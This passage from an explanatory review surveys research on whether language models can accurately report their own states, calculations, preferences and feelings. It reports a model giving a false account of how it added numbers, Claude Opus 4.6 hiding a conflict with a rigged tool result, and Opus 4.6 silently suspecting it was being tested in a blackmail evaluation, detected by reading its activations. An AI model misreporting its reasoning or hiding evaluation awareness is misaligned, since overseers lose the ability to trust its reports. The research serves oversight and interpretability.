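| Learned preferences, after practice | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Ordinary preferences, before practice | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary preferences, after practice | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The models couldn't have guessed their learned preferences from common sense, since Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. They also couldn't have inferred these preferences from their own choices, because no conversation contained both choices and reports. Unlike people, they had no remembered thoughts about earlier choices to consult.

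Still, the reports might not depend on the process of choosing. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether learning the preferences also disposed the models to describe them without introspection. Something like a stored fact that Macbeth likes low ceilings could produce both the choice and the report. If so, interfering with how the model compares two flats might change its choices but not its reports.

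The figures after practice are close to the 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found for people choosing homes, but those people did better than observers who had seen all their choices. The models may not need privileged access to report ordinary preferences, since another model could also guess what Jean Valjean would look for in a breakfast cereal. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) reports weaker results for models without special training. The feature that a model named as most important agreed only partly with the feature that seemed to drive its decision.

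### Calculations

Language models' self-reports are least accurate when they explain how the model computed something. The best-known case is Claude 3.5 Haiku's false account of how it added 36 and 59. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced the calculation and found two parallel processes. One estimated the size of the sum, and the other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ended in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, its explanation was that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

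Schoolbooks teach this method, and an outsider would have guessed it too. The model probably learned to explain addition from text that people wrote, and learned to add by getting better at predicting sums. Nothing in its training required the explanation to match the method.

A model can also mislead people about where an answer came from. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a software tool, which they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model answered 491 without mentioning the conflict, so anyone reading the reply would have assumed that the tool had produced that number. The researchers traced the answer and found that the model had worked it out while reading the question and had relied on that result more than on the tool's.

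Training can improve some of a model's reports about its own computation. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) describes models trained to report what their internal features respond to and to predict the effects of changing their activations or removing part of their input. Each model explained itself better than other models explained it, including more capable ones. But accuracy also depended on how similar the explaining model was to the one it explained, so the objection about similarity applies here too.

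### Information that a model can't yet use

A model might fail to report a state because the relevant information never reaches the place where it forms its answer. To test this, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, injected a pattern into one of nine numbered sentences and asked a model which one they had altered. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier, to answer the same question from the model's activations just before it replied. They used OLMo 3 32B, whose developers have published copies from many stages of its training.

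| Stage of training | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens of text | 98.3% | 11.1% (chance) |
| Finished base model, before training as a chatbot | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The information was therefore in the right place long before the model could report it. The probe scored 37.2%, better than chance, even on an untrained network with random weights. Early vision in people has a similar gap between the information present and what can be reported, but in the model, further training on ordinary text was enough to close it.

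The result also makes the model's eventual success less impressive, because if a simple classifier can find the altered sentence so easily, a model can report it without much access to the rest of its processing. Even the finished model was right only 37.7% of the time when Rubin and colleagues injected the pattern a few layers later.

### Signals that fade before the answer

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that a Qwen model detected injected concepts internally but then produced answers denying them. To find where the signal was lost, they injected a concept while the model processed the first exchange of a conversation, removed the injection, and then asked about it. They converted the activations at each of the model's 64 layers into words, as though that layer were the last.

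After an injection, "yes" began to appear at around layer 48, came close to 100% between layers 58 and 62, and fell sharply in the final two or three layers. A "yes" at layer 60 is not quite an answer, because the model is still processing at that point. But the same layers carried information about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected. With the best wording of the question, the researchers could identify "programming" from these layers almost every time and "death" 89% of the time, but never "cats" or "bread".

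In its actual answers, the model gave "yes" an average probability of 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. The researchers then added a document to the prompt that explained how a model can draw on its processing of earlier text and summarised Lindsey's findings. The probabilities rose to 39.9% with an injection and 0.8% without one. If we treat these probabilities as hit and false-alarm rates, d′ rose from about 0.1 to about 2.2, so the document seems to have made the model more sensitive to injections and not just more likely to answer "yes".

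The information may have helped for reasons other than its accuracy. With the same document, average accuracy across trials with and without an injection was 84% when the question wrongly said that researchers had retrained the model towards a concept, and 70% when it correctly described the injection. Accuracy was also 84% when the researchers replaced the document with meaningless filler and asked vaguely whether any concept seemed especially salient. In Llama 3.3 70B, the document reduced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. So a model's failure to report a state in response to one question is weak evidence that it can't report that state, and researchers have no rule for finding a question that works.

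### A learned habit of saying no

Chatbots learn to refuse some requests and to deny some things about themselves, which might also lead them to deny an injected thought. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) weakened Gemma 3 27B's learned tendency to refuse. The share of injections the model reported rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and the share for which it also named the right concept rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. False alarms rose from zero to 7.3%.

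The model's sensitivity (d′) may have changed, or only its response criterion. The later figures give a d′ of about 1.8. If the true false-alarm rate was originally 1%, d′ was about 1.1, so the model became better at detecting injections. If the rate was 0.1%, d′ was already about 1.8, and the model only became more likely to answer yes. In either case, the model's original answers greatly understated what it could detect.

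A small amount of extra training raised detection of injections by 75 percentage points for concepts not included in the training, without meaningfully increasing false alarms. The rate at which the model both reported an injection and named the concept rose by 55 points.

Macar and colleagues also traced how the model reaches its answer. Some internal features promote "no" by default. Injecting a concept activates other features that suppress these, allowing the model to output "yes". Different concepts activate different features, but these act on the same default.

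That default is an obstacle to honest reporting, but the training that makes chatbots cautious also seems to make their "yes" informative. The base version of Gemma, which had learned only to predict text, claimed to detect an injected thought on about 40% of trials with one and 42.3% of trials without one. OLMo detected injected thoughts accurately only after developers trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. It could locate an altered sentence before that training, so that ability must depend on something else.

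### Questions that change the state

Some reports fail because asking about a state changes it. Developers and researchers sometimes ask models to rate their own states numerically, including when assessing whether a model has any welfare to protect. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) checked such ratings in eight models with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. They trained probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity, and had each model hold 100 ten-turn conversations. After every turn they asked, for instance, how happy the model was "right now, from 0 to 9", then deleted the question so it could not affect the rest of the conversation.

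The probes seemed to measure something relevant, because when the researchers pushed a model's activations along the wellbeing probe, an independent model usually judged the replies to be happier. But over the course of a conversation, the probes' readings for wellbeing, interest and focus fell while the models' own ratings of these states rose. Where the reading before the question did predict the rating, it explained only 2.0% of the variation on average, compared with 13.6% for the reading at the moment the model began its answer.

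The question had shifted the reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with the same point after an ordinary message. A question about the length of the previous reply shifted it just as much, so the effect was not specific to questions about feelings. Asking for a single number may put a chatbot into a different state from ordinary conversation. People's emotions can also change when they report them, but a person who rates her headache usually has much the same headache afterwards.

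A model's rating might then be a fair report of its state as it answers. Some causal evidence supports this: pushing activations along a probe changed the matching rating in the expected direction in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. But in only 9 of the 32 did a rating follow its own probe more closely than it followed the other three. In Llama 3.1 8B, the happiness rating followed the interest probe far more closely than the wellbeing probe. Something inside the models affects the ratings, but the concept being rated doesn't identify it, much as with people who don't distinguish between their negative emotions. The larger models did no better than the smaller ones.

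### Reading what a model does not say

Researchers can avoid disturbing a state with a question if they read the activations instead. Probes require them to decide in advance what to look for. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), most of them at Anthropic, describe a method that turns activations into ordinary sentences. It works as follows:

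1. They make two copies of the model they want to study and give them some initial training on summaries of text.
2. The first copy receives an activation and writes a short description of it.
3. The second copy receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation.
4. Further training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close to the original.

A description that omits something important produces a poor reconstruction, so the first copy learns to include it. By the end of training, the reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. The training does not rely on the model's reports about itself.

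The researchers used it to find out whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected that it was being tested. In one test, the model learns that an engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair, and could use this to blackmail him. In one run, it declined to do so without mentioning any suspicion, but a description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". The researchers also examined 50 points in each response across 16 evaluations. In 10 of the evaluations, descriptions of more than 5% of the responses mentioned a test, and in 7 of those 10 the model never expressed this suspicion in its answers. The figure was 4% for ordinary coding conversations, and the two conversations responsible were about designing evaluations.

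Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that nobody can observe what the model really believed, so they made three checks instead. Descriptions mentioned tests more often for evaluations than for real use, and more often when the researchers strengthened the model's internal representation of being tested. They generally mentioned tests less often when the researchers rewrote the prompts to be more realistic. These results are good evidence that the model held information about being in a test, though they don't show how confident it was.

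Individual descriptions are less reliable and often include false details, such as the name of a king who does not appear in the passage. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also cites work showing that a system can pass the standard tests for such methods without any access to the model's activations. Better evidence comes from changing a description and checking whether the model's behaviour changes to match. When Opus 4.6 was about to finish a rhyme with "rabbit", the researchers edited the description to mention a mouse, converted it back into an activation, and added the difference to the model. The model then changed the rhyme about half the time.

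The model in the conversation doesn't produce these descriptions, so they aren't self-reports. They are more like brain scans with captions. But they show that a model's silence is as hard to interpret as a person's. Opus 4.6 may have been unable to report its suspicion, or may have had no reason to.

### Reports of feeling

Researchers can compare a model's report of a decision weight or an altered sentence with the thing it describes, but they have no comparable check for a feeling, and models' statements about feelings vary widely. In *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, DeTure (2026) analysed 4,595 conversations with 115 models. Each model chose a creative writing prompt "purely for your own enjoyment", responded to it, and then described what the activity had been like, partly on scales such as cool to warm.

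The models denied having preferences in 11.4% of conversations at the first step and in 18.0% when they described the activity. Most models rarely did this, but models in the Qwen 3.5 family did so 82% to 95% of the time at both steps. GPT-5.1's denial rate rose from 5% at the first step to 85% at the last, and Kimi-K2.5's rose from 2.5% to 100%.

DeTure attributes the denials to training and argues that companies have taught their models to misreport themselves. The survey compares finished models, so it can't establish this by itself. It also doesn't show that the denials are false, since a model can pick a writing prompt when asked without enjoying anything. But it is hard to read the answers as reports of a state, because a jump from 5% to 85% within a conversation is easier to explain by the wording of the questions than by a change in GPT-5.1's state.

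Affirmations are no more trustworthy. The survey cited research on introspection and asked for ratings on sixteen scales, which invites a description of an experience. Macar's results give causal evidence that training can change how often a model affirms a state that isn't there. One version of OLMo often reported injected thoughts when nothing had been injected, and the next stage of training almost eliminated these false reports. Training could presumably make a model claim to be happy in the same way.

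To get around this problem, Ethan Perez and Robert Long proposed in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* (2023) that developers train models on many questions about themselves that have checkable answers, while limiting any training that pushes them towards particular answers about consciousness or feelings. If a model learned to answer by consulting its own states, it might do the same when asked whether it was suffering. Perez and Long would then test whether its reports stayed consistent across contexts, under pressure and between similar models, and whether they matched its internal workings.

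The first part of the proposal has had some success. Training has improved models' reports of their behaviour, their decision weights and injected concepts, and Plunkett's models also got better at reporting preferences the training didn't cover. But the improvement has not generalised far. Binder's models did not get consistently better at most other tests of self-knowledge, and Plunkett and colleagues tested only choices between options.

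The rest of Perez and Long's proposal has gone less well. Few models have had anything close to the unbiased training they had in mind, because companies train chatbots on human descriptions of feelings and then on preferred ways of answering. Agreement between similar models is also weak evidence, since Song and colleagues found that similar models give similar answers without any privileged access to their own states. Martorell and Bianchi found that ratings of wellbeing matched internal measurements poorly.

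A model that reported all its checkable states correctly might still answer questions about suffering by drawing on what people have written. To find out whether those answers were accurate, researchers would need to identify suffering in a model without relying on what it says, and nobody knows how to do that.
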